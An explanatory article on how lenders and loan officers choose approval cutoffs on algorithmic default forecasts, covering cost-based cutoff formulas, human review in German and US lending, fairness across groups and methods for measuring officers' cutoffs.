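# How lenders set approval cutoffs on algorithmic default forecasts

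## From a default forecast to a loan decision

Credit scoring uses statistics to forecast whether a borrower will repay a loan. A lender enters what it knows about an applicant, such as income, existing debts and past repayments, into a model that estimates the probability of default (PD), which is the chance that the borrower will fail to repay as agreed. The lender must then decide how much risk to accept. Lenders usually do this by setting a cutoff, or threshold, and refusing the loan if the PD is above it, so a lower cutoff is stricter.

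Statisticians build the forecast, but managers and loan officers choose the cutoff, and they can choose badly even when the forecast is good. Lenders turn away profitable borrowers if the cutoff is too low and make too many bad loans if it is too high. It is hard to establish how close people come to the right cutoff, because researchers usually infer cutoffs from approvals and refusals and rarely ask for them directly.

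### From borrower data to a PD

*Logistic credit scoring*, a course text, works through the whole path on a file of 29,083 past loans. Its models learn from 19,388 of them, and the other 9,695 serve as a test. The method is logistic regression, which adds up a borrower's characteristics, each with a weight estimated from past loans, and converts the sum into a probability. The simplest model in the text uses age alone. With p for the PD, it reads:

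log(p / (1 − p)) = −1.90097 − 0.00623 × age

For an 18-year-old, the model gives log-odds of default of −2.0131, which convert to odds of 0.1336 to 1 and a probability of default (PD) of 11.78%. For a 60-year-old, the PD is 9.32%. Age alone barely separates good borrowers from bad ones. A model with more variables separates them much better, with PDs in the test file ranging from nearly zero to 85.44%.

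Lenders often express the result as a score or grade. Kiefer and Larson note in *Specification and Informational Issues in Credit Scoring* that consumer scores usually rise as the PD falls, whereas grades for business borrowers usually rise with the PD. Either way, the lender compares the number with a critical value.

A cutoff at a stated PD makes sense only if the forecasts are calibrated, meaning that about 10% of applicants given a PD of 10% default. In a rough check using the course figures, some 151 of the roughly 970 borrowers in the test file with PDs between 14.67% and 19.95% defaulted. That is 15.6%, which falls within the range. A model can rank applicants correctly without being calibrated. If it doubled every PD, applicants would still be in the right order, but a lender with a 10% cutoff would refuse people whose true risk was only just above 5%.

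### The two errors

Unless its forecasts are perfect, a lender using any cutoff will approve some loans that default and refuse some applicants who would have repaid. The counts below come from the fuller model in *Logistic credit scoring*, at cutoffs of 15% and 19.95%.

| Outcome among 9,695 borrowers | Cutoff 15% | Cutoff 19.95% |
|---|---|---|
| Approved and repaid | 6,554 | 7,309 |
| Approved and defaulted | 308 | 447 |
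| Refused, would have repaid | 2,081 | 1,326 |
| Refused, would have defaulted | 752 | 613 |

The looser cutoff approves 755 more good loans and 139 more that default, or between five and six good loans for each extra bad one. Whether that is worthwhile depends on what a repaid loan earns and what a default costs, and the table includes neither. Counting correct decisions does not help, because most people repay. Approving everyone would be right 89.07% of the time in this file, compared with 75.36% for the 15% cutoff.

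A working lender also has no such table. Everyone in the file received a loan, so the outcome of each hypothetical refusal is on record. In real lending, an approved loan that defaults appears in the accounts, but a refused applicant who would have repaid goes elsewhere or goes without, and the lender never learns of the mistake. Kiefer and Larson ask whether the bank is making loans it shouldn't make and whether it is failing to make loans it should. The bank's repayment records can answer the first question, but it has no data on the second. Researchers call this gap the selective labels problem, and it makes cutoffs hard to study as well as hard to set.

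### House cutoffs and personal cutoffs

A loan application can face two cutoffs. A credit policy committee, or whoever does that job at a smaller lender, sets a house cutoff for all applicants for a given kind of loan. A loan officer (the term here includes underwriters) applies a personal cutoff to cases the house rule leaves open, and when overriding the recommendation of the model or the house cutoff. The house cutoff is normally a number in a policy, while the personal one is often just a habit that the officer may never have put a figure on.

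Officers also have information that the model lacks. Kiefer and Larson describe the "feel" that an experienced officer may get for an applicant in person, from promptness at appointments or vague answers to questions. Such soft information is hard to record as data, but it can sometimes be done. The *Small Business Lending Survey* (2024) from the FDIC, the US agency that insures bank deposits, gives the example of an officer who reads a business plan and assigns it a numeric rating. Soft information makes it hard to infer an officer's personal cutoff from an approval. An officer who approves an applicant with a PD of 12% when the house cutoff is 10% may be willing to run more risk than the committee, or may think that the model is wrong about this applicant and that the true risk is 7%.

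Lenders often choose their cutoffs less scientifically than they build their forecasting models. According to Lieli and White, in *The Construction of Empirical Credit Scoring Rules Based on Maximization Principles*, lenders customarily use one uniform cutoff and often choose it by a simple rule of thumb, such as a default probability of one half or some quantile of the estimated probabilities.

A 50% cutoff, which refuses applicants who are more likely to default than to repay, would be right if approving a borrower who defaults cost the lender as much as refusing one who would have repaid. For most loans the default costs more, because it can wipe out much of the principal, while a repaid loan earns only interest. In the course data, a 50% cutoff would refuse fewer than one applicant in ten and admit borrowers whose chance of default was close to 50%.

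Under a quantile rule, the lender instead chooses what share of applicants to approve, for instance the safest 80%, and sets the cutoff at the highest PD in that group. In *Logistic credit scoring* this gives the 19.95% cutoff in the table, and 5.76% of the approved loans default. Approving only 65% lowers the default rate to 3.71%. The rule is easy to run and only requires the forecasts to rank applicants correctly, but the cutoff depends on who applies. If applicants get riskier in a recession, a lender that still approves 80% will accept higher PDs without having decided to.

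The average default rate can also mislead a committee. In the course data, raising the approval rate from 65% to 80% adds 1,454 loans, of which 213 (14.6%) default. That is about two and a half times the average rate across all approved loans. The case for loosening or tightening the cutoff depends on the risk of applicants near it, which a committee cannot see from the overall rate alone.

Lieli and White object to uniform cutoffs because loans differ in what they earn and in what the lender loses on a default. They think the best cutoff therefore varies by contract. A cruder alternative to a single cutoff is to sort applicants into bands. The lender approves low-risk applicants on standard terms, charges the middle group more or attaches conditions, and refuses the rest. Banks can also have a person review the middle group.

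### A traffic light in German lending

*The Human in the Loop in automated credit lending* (2025), from the Alexander von Humboldt Institute for Internet and Society (HIIG) in Berlin, describes an arrangement of this last kind. HIIG interviewed people who work in and around German lending and traced how banks process an application. Front-desk staff take the application, advise the customer and help prevent input errors. A credit bureau such as Schufa typically supplies a score based on income, debts and repayment behaviour. The bank's own model uses this score and shows its recommendation as a traffic light. Green means immediate approval and red means immediate refusal. Yellow means the recommendation is unclear, so a risk analyst reviews the applicant's finances and makes the final decision.

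The bank has in effect fixed two cutoffs, one at each edge of the yellow band, and left analysts to apply their own cutoffs between them. If, for illustration, green ended at a PD of 5% and red began at 15%, an analyst with a personal cutoff of 8% would refuse applicants between 8% and 14%, while a colleague with a cutoff of 14% would approve them. A wider yellow band therefore gives analysts' attitudes to risk more room to affect loan decisions.

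Front-desk employees can see the scores but have no authority over the decision when the light is clear. Exceptions still happen. A business customer advisor told HIIG about parents on parental leave who the advisor would never have expected to be offered a mortgage by the bank. A caseworker found their situation understandable and said, "Just process it manually." Their drop in income was temporary, which a rigid rule may not account for.

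A credit risk manager in the same study maintained that humans ultimately make the decision. That is true of yellow cases and exceptions like the mortgage, but hard to reconcile with the green and red cases. HIIG also found that most of these systems use fixed if-then rules, that adaptive AI is still uncommon, and that some employees did not know which kind they were working with. It warns that such staff may accept recommendations uncritically or question them too much. Interviews can establish the route an application takes, but they are weak evidence of whether analysts then decide well, so HIIG's confidence that human judgement is indispensable goes further than its method can support.

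### What the US mortgage systems return

In the United States, the cutoff for many mortgages comes from outside the lender. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, two government-sponsored companies, buy mortgages from lenders, and each runs a system that assesses a loan before purchase. Fannie Mae's is Desktop Underwriter (DU). The selling guide that contains Fannie Mae's *B3-2-11, DU Underwriting Findings Report* (2022) lists four results:

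- Approve/Eligible: the risk is acceptable and the loan meets Fannie Mae's other requirements.
- Approve/Ineligible: the risk is acceptable, but the loan fails some other requirement.
- Refer with Caution: the risk is higher than Fannie Mae accepts for loans that go through DU.
- Out of Scope: DU cannot assess this kind of loan.

The lender makes the loan decision after receiving one of these recommendations. After a Refer with Caution, the lender should check the data for errors, look for extenuating circumstances behind a bad credit record, and resubmit the case if anything has changed, according to Fannie Mae's *B3-2-07, Refer with Caution Recommendations* (2023). If the result stands, the lender cannot sell the mortgage as a DU loan, but it may underwrite the application by hand where the product allows. Even after an Approve, Fannie Mae's *B3-2-01, General Information on DU* (2021) requires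 lenders to use "prudent underwriting judgment" and to look for contradictory or derogatory information that DU did not analyse, such as a foreclosure that appears in the credit report but that DU failed to detect. Such information can justify a different decision.

Freddie Mac's Loan Product Advisor system sorts loans into two main risk classes, Accept and Caution. A Caution "is not rejection", according to Freddie Mac's *Tips for Reviewing Caution Mortgages*, and its *Underwriting Reminders for Loan Product Advisor Caution Risk Class Mortgages* (2023) leaves the final lending decision to people at the lender.

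Underwriters who work from these results see a category instead of a PD. Showing a forecast as one of a few classes rather than an exact number is called coarsening, and it hides how far a loan is from the cutoff. Freddie Mac has partly reversed this since October 2024 by adding messages to some Caution results that identify the loan as "close". According to Freddie Mac's *Loan Product Advisor FAQ*, this means that a reasonable change to income, down payment or reserves could make an Accept more likely. Loan originators are free to ignore these messages.

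### Which loans still reach a person

Automation has gone furthest in small consumer loans. Upstart, a US company whose models serve more than 100 banks and credit unions, says over 90% of its loans are fully automated, meaning that its own staff don't intervene. *Upstart Says Originations Leap as Consumer Credit Strength Improves* (PYMNTS) gives 91% for the third quarter of 2025. Both figures cover only loans that went ahead, so they don't show how Upstart and its partners handled rejected applicants.

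Established banks in Europe are more cautious. The European Central Bank (ECB), which supervises the largest banks in the euro area, held workshops in 2025 with 13 banks, ten of which used AI for credit scoring. The ECB's *AI workshops with banks 2025* (2025) reports that these models support human decisions, except for small retail loans, which banks automate "sometimes" according to one slide and "often" according to another. *AI's impact on banking* (Singh, Schupbach and colleagues, 2025) adds that the banks aim for more human validation as the risk rises, but cautions against generalising from so small a sample. The banks supplied this information themselves, and they define "human in the loop" differently. The ECB found that at some banks it means only explaining a decision to a customer who asks.

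Cometa draws a similar contrast between types of lender in *Fintech and traditional banks supervisory perspectives*. At traditional banks, expert judgement significantly influences decisions and credit committees provide human oversight, while at fintech lenders people often see only the cases that the system escalates.

People still make most business lending decisions. The best US figures come from the FDIC's 2022 survey of a nationally representative sample of banks. Outside credit cards, one bank in ten had a scoring system that could partly or fully automate the underwriting of some small-business loans. Fewer than one in thirty let such a system approve loans automatically, and fewer than one in a hundred did so for a loan of $250,000. Lenders have since started using AI to prepare these decisions. PYMNTS's *AI Is Changing How Banks Decide Who Gets a Business Loan* (2026) describes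 tools that score the borrower and draft the loan memo before the request reaches the bankers who will decide on it.

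## The cutoff that incentives imply

A lender can work out its most profitable cutoff from two amounts of money: what it gains if a borrower repays and what it loses if the borrower defaults. Call them G and L. An applicant with a PD of p repays with probability 1 − p, so approving the loan brings in (1 − p) × G on average and costs p × L on average. Refusing earns nothing. The lender should therefore approve when

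(1 − p) × G > p × L

which is true whenever p is below

p* = G / (G + L).

Suppose a repaid loan earns the lender $800 and a default costs it $5,000. The lender then expects to break even on an applicant with a PD of 800/5,800, or 13.8%, so that is the cutoff. An applicant with a PD of 10% would earn the lender $220 on average, and one with a PD of 20% would cost it $360.

These amounts are invented, but the ratio between them is realistic for some products. According to *One Threshold Doesn't Fit All* (Meursault, Moulton and colleagues, 2022), a lender with a typical prime credit card portfolio may need as many as six profitable accounts to make up for one that it writes off. For subprime cards, the figure is closer to three. Those ratios imply cutoffs of 14.3% and 25%.

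By the same arithmetic, the 15% cutoff was the better of the two in the course data. Raising it to 19.95% added 755 loans that were repaid and 139 that defaulted. At $800 of profit per repaid loan and $5,000 of loss per default, the added loans would have gained $604,000 and lost $695,000, for a net loss of $91,000.

The formula does not depend on who applies. *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness* (2026) makes the point that, for threshold rules in general, the best threshold depends on the costs and on the risk at each score, not on how many people have that score. If a recession leaves G and L unchanged, the lender should therefore keep its cutoff and approve a smaller share of applicants, which a quantile rule does not allow.

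### The officer's own cutoff

The formula applies to anyone who gains from repaid loans and loses from defaults, including a loan officer, whose gains and losses may differ from the lender's. Suppose an officer gets a $10 bonus for each repaid loan and expects each default to cost $190 in lost bonuses and prospects. The officer's incentive-optimal cutoff is 10/200, or 5%, while the lender-optimal cutoff is 13.8%. If the officer instead received 1% of every profit and bore 1% of every loss, the amounts would be $8 and $50, and the two cutoffs would match. A commission on every approval, with no penalty for defaults, would give the officer an incentive to approve everyone. Actual pay contracts are more complicated than these examples.

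Paying an officer for correct decisions also changes the cutoff. Suppose an officer earns $10 for approving someone who repays, $10 for refusing someone who would have defaulted, and nothing for a mistake. Approving then pays 10 × (1 − p) on average and refusing pays 10 × p, so the officer should approve anyone with a PD below 50%. This is the 50% rule of thumb again, which *Misclassification cost-sensitive ensemble learning* (2020) derives for any case where both errors cost the same. Approving an applicant with a PD of 45% therefore makes sense for the officer but gives the lender an expected loss of $1,810. No lender could run the scheme in full, because it can't know which refused applicants would have defaulted. Experimenters can run it using old loans with known outcomes.

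### What a misplaced cutoff costs

If 1,000 people apply to the lender in the example and their PDs are spread evenly from 0 to 40%, there are 25 applicants in each percentage point. Moving the cutoff d percentage points away from 13.8% then lowers profit by $725 × d².

| Cutoff | Loans approved | Expected profit | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 125 | $81,900 | $56,100 |
| 9.4% | 235 | $123,900 | $14,000 |
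| 12% | 300 | $135,600 | $2,300 |
| 13.8% | 345 | $137,900 | $0 |
| 20% | 500 | $110,000 | $27,900 |
| 27.6% | 690 | about $0 | $137,900 |
| 40% | 1,000 | −$360,000 | $497,900 |

A cutoff of 9.4% is half as far from the best cutoff as 5% is, so it leads to half as many wrong decisions, and each one costs half as much on average. The total cost is therefore a quarter as large. Refusing someone with a PD of 13% loses the lender only $46, but a 5% cutoff also refuses people with PDs of 6%, who are worth $452 each.

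A lender that looked only at the loans it made could easily mistake the 5% cutoff for a success. Those loans would have an average default rate of 2.5% and earn $655 each, compared with $400 each at the best cutoff. But the lender's total profit would be $56,100 lower than at the best cutoff, because it would reject additional loans that are profitable on average.

Winterfeldt and Edwards (1973), in *Costs and Payoffs in Perceptual Research*, derived the same kind of curve for psychology experiments that pay people for their judgments. If both kinds of correct answer pay equally and the probabilities are spread evenly, any cutoff between 25% and 75% loses at most about 8% of the best expected pay. They concluded that payoffs are a weak way to instruct people, because someone with a poor cutoff earns almost as much as someone with a perfect one. Raising all the payments puts more money at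 stake but leaves the percentage unchanged. A misplaced cutoff in such an experiment is therefore hard to interpret, since the participant may reasonably have decided that greater care wasn't worth the effort. A misplaced cutoff can lose a much larger share in the lending example, where a 10% cutoff loses 7.6% of the best profit and a 5% cutoff loses 41%.

The cost of a wrong cutoff depends on how many applicants fall between it and the right one, and real applicants are not spread evenly. Where most applicants have low PDs, a cutoff that is far too strict shuts out a large part of the market, while one that is somewhat too loose may let in only a few extra people. In the course data, the looser cutoff changed the decision for about one borrower in eleven and cost $91,000, about 2.5% of the profit at the 15% cutoff.

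### Loans of different size and price

One cutoff can be right for every loan only if the ratio of G to L is the same for all of them. Size alone need not change the cutoff, because a loan twice as large that earns $1,600 or loses $10,000 still has a cutoff of 13.8%. If a higher interest rate raised the gain on the smaller loan to $1,200, its cutoff would rise to 19.4%. The cutoff also depends on how much the lender can recover after a default. *Ensemble of Example-Dependent Cost-Sensitive Decision Trees* (2015) sets the cost of approving a defaulter at the credit line times the share that the lender loses, so the cost differs from customer to customer.

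Lieli and White base their case against uniform cutoffs on this argument and illustrate it with 1,000 loans from a German bank in the early 1980s, 300 of which defaulted. The data did not include interest rates, so they assumed a rate ten percentage points above the yield on a government bond. They also assumed the lender recovers 95% of the principal on the smallest loans, falling to 50% on loans above DM 9,000. Under these assumptions, a one-year loan of DM 900 earns about DM 43 more than a government bond if the borrower repays and loses about DM 116 if the borrower defaults, which gives a cutoff of 27%. For a one-year loan of DM 10,000, the gain is about DM 480 and the loss about DM 5,410, which gives a cutoff of 8%.

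They estimated a default model on 600 of the loans, chosen at random, applied it to the other 400, and repeated this 250 times. With a uniform cutoff at a PD of 21.5%, the lender earned DM 4.30 less per applicant than it would have earned from government bonds. With a separate cutoff for each loan, it earned DM 9.41 more than from bonds. The lender approved about 45% of applicants under either rule, and 13.1% of the approved loans defaulted under the separate cutoffs, compared with 12.5% under the uniform one. The improvement came from taking risks on loans where a default cost less.

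Lieli and White guessed the interest rates and made recovery fall with loan size to give the variable cutoff a larger role, so these figures are not estimates of what real lenders lose by using uniform cutoffs. The size of the gain depends on those choices, though the logic of their argument does not. A uniform cutoff may cost a lender little if its loans are much alike.

### Limited funds and limited losses

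Lieli and White also assume that the lender never runs out of money to lend. Kiefer and Larson, who use the same cutoff formula, add that a bank should start with the safest applicants and lend only "as funds are available". Suppose the lender in the example can fund just 200 loans of equal size. It should approve the 200 safest applicants, which puts its cutoff at 8%. The loan to the riskiest of them is worth $336, and the lender turns away about 145 people with PDs between 8% and 13.8% whose loans would also have been profitable.

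When loans differ in size, the lender has to consider how much cash each one uses. *The Financing of Debt Relief* (2026) derives the rule for a fixed budget, which is to rank cases by expected gain per dollar and fund them in that order until the money runs out. This rule may exclude a large loan that would earn more than any of the smaller loans funded instead.

*Cost-Sensitive Evaluation for Binary Classifiers* (2025) treats scarcity differently by assuming that the money a refused applicant would have borrowed goes to another customer with an average risk of default, which makes a refusal less costly. In the running example, if the lender could always find another customer with a PD of 10% on the same terms, it would earn $220 by lending to that customer instead, so it should refuse anyone with a PD above 10%.

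Banks may also have to limit their losses. *Escaping the Subprime Trap in Algorithmic Lending* (2025) models banks that pursue profit but must keep the chance of a large loss below a fixed level. These banks may have to refuse applicants whose loans would be profitable on average. Bertsimas and Orfanoudaki prove in *Algorithmic Insurance* (2021) that, for decision makers who care most about extreme losses, the penalty for misplacing the threshold grows at least with the square of the error, a pattern similar to that of expected profit in the table above. Their case study covers breast cancer screening, so it offers no figures for lending. All these constraints make strict cutoffs hard to judge from outside, because a lender with an 8% cutoff may be too cautious or may be short of money.

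### Forecasts that are wrong or uncertain

The calculations so far have taken the PDs as correct. Suppose the model halves every PD. A lender that applied its 13.8% cutoff to these forecasts would approve people with true PDs of up to 27.6%, and in the example it would lose its entire profit. A model that doubled every PD would make the lender too strict and cost it about $34,500. The lender could correct either mistake by halving or doubling the cutoff to match, if it knew about the problem. *Misclassification cost-sensitive ensemble learning* describes a way to do this without diagnosing the model, by trying every possible cutoff on past cases and keeping the one with the lowest cost. But a lender's past cases include only applicants it approved, so this method is better at showing that a cutoff is too loose than that it is too strict.

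A forecasting error costs money only if it puts an applicant on the wrong side of the cutoff. Forecasting 2% for someone whose true PD is 8% doesn't change the decision, while forecasting 13% for someone at 15% leads to a bad loan. Standard methods fit the model to the data at all PDs, even where the decision is obvious. Lieli and White instead chose the model's weights to maximise profit, which makes accuracy near the cutoff count most, and the lender's gain over government bonds rose from DM 9.41 to DM 16.12 per applicant.

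General measures of calibration can therefore be a poor guide to how much a lender would lose by trusting a model. *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) notes that expected calibration error, a common summary of the gap between forecasts and observed rates, sets only a loose upper limit on that loss. *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability* (2025) proposes measuring miscalibration as the payoff a decision maker loses by trusting the forecasts.

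The problem is harder when nobody knows in what way the model is wrong. *Regret in Treatment Choice when Welfare Varies with an Uncertain Event* (Dominitz and Manski, 2026) studies this case using maximum regret. Regret is what a decision maker loses compared with someone who knows the true probabilities, and maximum regret is the largest such loss across all the situations that might be real. If the forecasts are correct, the maximum regret from a misplaced cutoff is its distance from the right one. In the running example, each percentage point of distance is worth $58 per applicant, so a 5% cutoff has a maximum regret of about $510, the profit the lender forgoes by refusing someone with a PD just above 5%.

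When a model is flawed, the usual threshold may not be the best. Dominitz and Manski calculated maximum regret for a population with four equally common types of people, on a scale where the best outcome is worth 1 and the worst 0. The best threshold for correct forecasts was 50%. A straight-line model, which cannot fit every pattern of risk across the four types, had a maximum regret of 0.34 at that threshold but 0.30 at 30% or 70%.

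Another of their calculations supports Lieli and White. In it, the right thresholds for the four types were 90%, 70%, 30% and 10%. A single threshold for everyone gave a maximum regret of at least 0.28 even with perfect forecasts, while ignoring the forecasts and choosing the safer treatment for each type gave 0.20.

Those results describe worst cases, and the thresholds are much further apart than cutoffs for similar loans are likely to be. Maximum regret can also be lower when the lender knows something about the pattern of risk. When Dominitz and Manski assumed that risk never falls from one type to the next, the straight-line model's maximum regret at the 50% threshold dropped from 0.34 to 0.08. Lenders often know this kind of thing, for example that more missed payments mean more risk. Dominitz and Manski mention credit scoring as an application but use no loan data, so it remains unknown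 how much a flawed model should move a real lender's cutoff.

They also describe an earlier rule of Manski's for a decision maker who knows only a range. Suppose a lender knows only that an applicant's PD is between 5% and 25%. Approving could cost as much as $650 on average, and refusing could forgo as much as $510. To minimize its maximum regret, the lender should compare the midpoint of the range, 15%, with its cutoff of 13.8%, and refuse because the midpoint is higher. A lender willing to make a best guess of 12% would approve the same applicant.

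Such ranges are likely to be wide above the cutoff, where the lender has no repayment records. Kiefer and Larson suggest that banks experiment by varying their scoring rules. In the running example, a hundred trial loans to people with PDs of 16% would cost an expected $12,800, and the lender would learn whether that forecast was right. The cutoff that maximises profit on today's applicants can therefore be too strict for a lender that will use what it learns for years.

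### Groups for which the model errs differently

A model can be more accurate for some groups than for others. Meursault and colleagues, at the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, studied this with US credit records from 2000 to 2021. They compared people in lower-income neighbourhoods, where the median income is below 80% of the metropolitan area's, with everyone else. They then simulated a lender that approves people according to their forecast risk of falling at least 90 days behind on any debt within two years. Each default cost this lender four times what a repaid loan earned, which implies a cutoff at a forecast risk of 20%.

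With one cutoff for everybody, the lender approved 85% of creditworthy people in lower-income areas and 91% in other areas. The forecasts were worse at separating people who would repay from people who would not in lower-income areas. Meursault and colleagues loosened the cutoff for those areas until the two approval rates matched, which they report reduced simulated profit by about 0.6%. The share of residents in lower-income areas who got a loan and repaid it rose from 58.6% to 68.2%, and the share who got one and defaulted rose from 2.3% to 4.1%.

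These shares are hard to reconcile with the lost profit. For every 100 residents, the lender made 9.6 more good loans and 1.8 more bad ones. If four good loans offset one bad one, profit should have risen. About 16% of the additional borrowers defaulted, which is below the 20% cutoff. If that is right, the single cutoff was already too strict for lower-income areas, and the estimated 0.6% cost should be treated with caution.

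A lender might give a group its own cutoff either to correct the model's errors or to make lending fairer. If the model overstates the group's PDs, a looser cutoff corrects the error and increases the lender's profit. If the PDs are right and the loans have the same G and L, a common cutoff is the most profitable, and loosening it for one group gives up profit for fairness. Lieli and White show how to include such an aim in the formula by adding a value for approving certain applicants. If each approval in a target group were worth an extra $500 to the lender in the running example, that group's cutoff would rise from 13.8% to 22.4%.

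Meursault and colleagues think it unclear whether US fair lending law permits cutoffs based on neighbourhood, since location can be a proxy for race. They suggest starting with special purpose credit programmes, which the law does allow for people who would otherwise be unlikely to get credit.

### An officer who knows more than the model

Soft information changes an applicant's PD but not the cutoff. Winterfeldt and Edwards give a standard result for combining new evidence with earlier probabilities and payoffs, which is easiest to apply in odds. If the lender gains $800 when a loan is repaid and loses $5,000 when it defaults, it should approve applicants whose odds of default are below 800/5,000, or 0.16. An applicant with a model PD of 20% has odds of 0.25, which is too high. Suppose the officer learns that the applicant has just signed a long contract with a reliable customer, and that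 such contracts are twice as common among borrowers who repay as among those who default. This halves the odds to 0.125, a PD of 11.1%, so the officer should approve.

The further an applicant is from the cutoff, the stronger the evidence needed to change the decision. At a model PD of 20%, a favourable fact needs to be about 1.6 times as common among people who repay as among people who default. At 40% it needs to be more than four times as common, and few impressions from an interview are likely to be that informative. The evidence must also be new, because an officer who marks an applicant down for a low income already included in the model's forecast counts the same fact twice.

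### What is best for borrowers

The lender's cutoff doesn't reflect how the loan affects the borrower. Meursault and colleagues count a looser cutoff as harming borrowers who default, because a default damages their finances and makes it harder to borrow again. They count a strict cutoff as harming creditworthy people who are refused. The same formula can represent these interests if G is the borrower's benefit from a loan that is repaid and L is the harm to the borrower from a default.

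Suppose the benefit is $2,000 and the harm is $6,000. Borrowers would then gain on average at any PD below 25%, and the lender's cutoff of 13.8% would exclude many people whom a loan would help. For a small, expensive loan, the lender's cutoff can instead be higher than the borrower's. If the benefit were $300 and the harm $3,000, the borrower's cutoff would be 9.1%, and a lender with a cutoff of 13.8% would approve people who would be better off without the loan.

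Charging more interest raises the lender's cutoff and lowers the borrower's. An extra $400 in interest lifts the lender's cutoff from 13.8% to 19.4%. The borrower pays that $400, so in the first of these cases the borrower's cutoff falls from 25% to 21.1%. Meursault and colleagues acknowledge that they ignore this effect when they treat every creditworthy person who gets a loan as better off, whatever its terms.

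## How a person's cutoff is measured

The cutoff a loan officer uses is harder to find than the profitable cutoff, which follows from what the lender gains and loses on each loan. A researcher can ask the officer, which gives a stated cutoff, or infer it from approvals and refusals, which gives a revealed cutoff. The two can differ. For example, an officer who claims to approve no one with a forecast default risk above 10% may routinely approve applicants at 14%.

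### Asking for a cutoff

The most direct method is to ask officers for a cutoff and then apply it to their cases. If the answer binds them, they have a reason to give it honestly. An officer who wants to lend up to a PD of 12% but states 8% loses every applicant in between and gains nothing.

In what economists call the strategy method, people choose in advance for every case that might arise, and their choice for the case that does arise counts. *What shifts threshold distributions in social contagions?* (2025) uses this method to study how people adopt new products. Participants start with a box worth a sure 100 points and can switch to a risky box that pays 300 points or nothing. They choose whether to switch if none, one, two, three or four of their peers do. A person's threshold is the number of peers it takes to make them switch. Separate tasks measure how likely participants think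 the risky box is to pay and how willing they are to take risks.

A lending version would replace peers with default probabilities. Loan officers would go down a list from 1% to 40% and mark where they would stop approving, and the experimenter would then draw an applicant and apply that cutoff. No published experiment appears to have done this with loan officers. Dreyfuss and Hoong (2025) came closest in *Calibrated Coarsening*, where they asked 149 loan specialists what score an applicant should need for an AI model to display "Yes". But that cutoff only determines when the signal appears, and the specialist can ignore the signal.

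### Fitting a curve to approvals

Researchers more often infer the cutoff from decisions. They show someone many applicants with different forecasts, record the approvals, and fit a curve for the chance of approval at each PD. A common choice is the logistic curve:

chance of approval = 1 / (1 + e^(b × (PD − c)))

When the PD equals c, the chance of approval is 50%, so c is the revealed cutoff. The slope, b, measures consistency. Suppose two officers both have a cutoff of 12%. The first has a b of 1 per percentage point and approves 88% of applicants at a PD of 10% and 12% at a PD of 14%. The second has a b of 0.2 and approves 60% and 40%, so the second officer's decisions depend much less on the forecast.

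The choice of cases limits how precisely the cutoff can be estimated. If a perfectly consistent officer sees PDs of 5%, 10%, 15% and 20% and approves the first two, the cutoff could be anywhere between 10% and 15%. Careless decisions can also shift the estimate. If the less consistent officer approved one file in five without considering it, approvals would fall to 50% at a PD of 14.6%, even though the officer would still be applying a 12% cutoff to the other files.

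The measured cutoff also depends on how people perceive the displayed probability. *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* (Nizri, Azaria and colleagues, 2025) uses a formula from prospect theory, a psychological account of choices under risk, in which small chances feel larger than they are and large ones feel smaller. With the paper's setting for Americans, a PD of 7.5% feels like 13.8%. Someone who meant to stop approving loans at 13.8% would then stop at a displayed 7.5%, and the fitted curve would put the cutoff at 7.5%.

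Nizri and colleagues asked lay participants to rate from 1 to 5 how likely they were to approve a loan, then let them revise the rating after seeing the forecast chance of repayment. Ratings followed the forecasts more closely when the researchers adjusted the forecasts to offset the formula. The researchers measured this as a correlation, which doesn't show where a person's cutoff is, because a strict lender's ratings can follow the forecasts as closely as a lenient lender's.

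### When the officer knows more than the model

Soft information causes more trouble for curve fitting. For example, 100 applicants might all have a forecast of 10%, while interviews show that 50 have a true risk of 4% and the other 50 a true risk of 16%. An officer with the correct cutoff for the running example, 13.8%, correctly approves the first 50 and refuses the rest. A researcher who has only the forecasts sees that half the applicants with a 10% forecast were approved, and wrongly concludes that the cutoff is 10%. The officer then looks almost four points too strict, and also inconsistent, because applicants with identical forecasts got different answers.

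Any cutoff between 4% and 16% would have produced the same 100 decisions. Adding applicants with other forecasts may not pin down the cutoff. Suppose interviews uncover a serious problem with one applicant in five, who is three times as risky as forecast, and the other four are half as risky. The same officer would then approve four applicants in five at every forecast from 4.6% to 27.6%, and nobody above that. The approval rate would fall below 50% at 27.6%, twice the officer's true cutoff.

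Curve fitting is therefore safest in experiments where participants know nothing that the forecast leaves out, and much less safe in a bank, where officers meet applicants and are supposed to use what they learn.

### Asking for the officer's own estimate

One remedy is to ask officers how likely they think each applicant is to default, and to fit the curve to their estimates instead of the model's. In the interview example, the officer would report 4% and 16%, so the cutoff would lie between them. The officer's decisions on more applicants, with estimates of 12% to 15%, would narrow that range.

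The same question separates a changed belief from a changed cutoff. An officer who would have approved an applicant may refuse after seeing a model's forecast, and the refusal alone doesn't show which of the two changed. The forecast may have raised the officer's estimate of the default risk from 10% to 15% while the cutoff stayed at 13.8%, or it may have made the officer more cautious, lowering the cutoff to 8% while the estimate stayed at 10%.

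Green and Chen (2021), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessments Can Alter Human Decision-Making Processes in High-Stakes Government Contexts*, built an experiment with 2,140 lay participants around this distinction. They separated predicting the risk from weighing it against other aims, such as helping people who need a loan. Earlier experiments had asked 83 law students and 340 judges for simulated sentences with and without a risk forecast. Green and Chen point out that comparing those sentences can't show whether the forecast affected the prediction or the weighing. They instead estimated the chance of refusal at each level of perceived risk, and found that in their loan task the forecast also changed how participants weighed risk against other aims.

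Evidence of this kind from lending professionals is still scarce. Busetta and colleagues (2026), in *Discretion, Information, and Credit Screening*, registered a trial with about 300 Italian bank employees and credit professionals. Participants estimate the chance that a payment will run more than 90 days late within a year, and rate on a scale how willing they are to let the application proceed. They answer both questions again after getting more information about the applicant. The registered plan doesn't include a stated cutoff.

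Stated estimates also have weaknesses. Dreyfuss and Hoong paid their specialists for accuracy with a binarized scoring rule, which offers a fixed prize and gives people the best chance of winning it when they report what they believe. In a standard version, the chance of winning is one minus the squared error, with a default counted as 1 and repayment as 0. Someone who believes the PD is 10% then has a 91% chance of winning by reporting 10% and a 90% chance by reporting 20%, which gives them little reason to think hard about the difference.

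Dreyfuss and Hoong also asked for the estimate and the decision on the same page. Most of their specialists switched from approval to refusal near the 50% cutoff that their pay implied, but some may have adjusted the estimate to suit a decision they had already made. That would make their cutoffs look sharper than they are.

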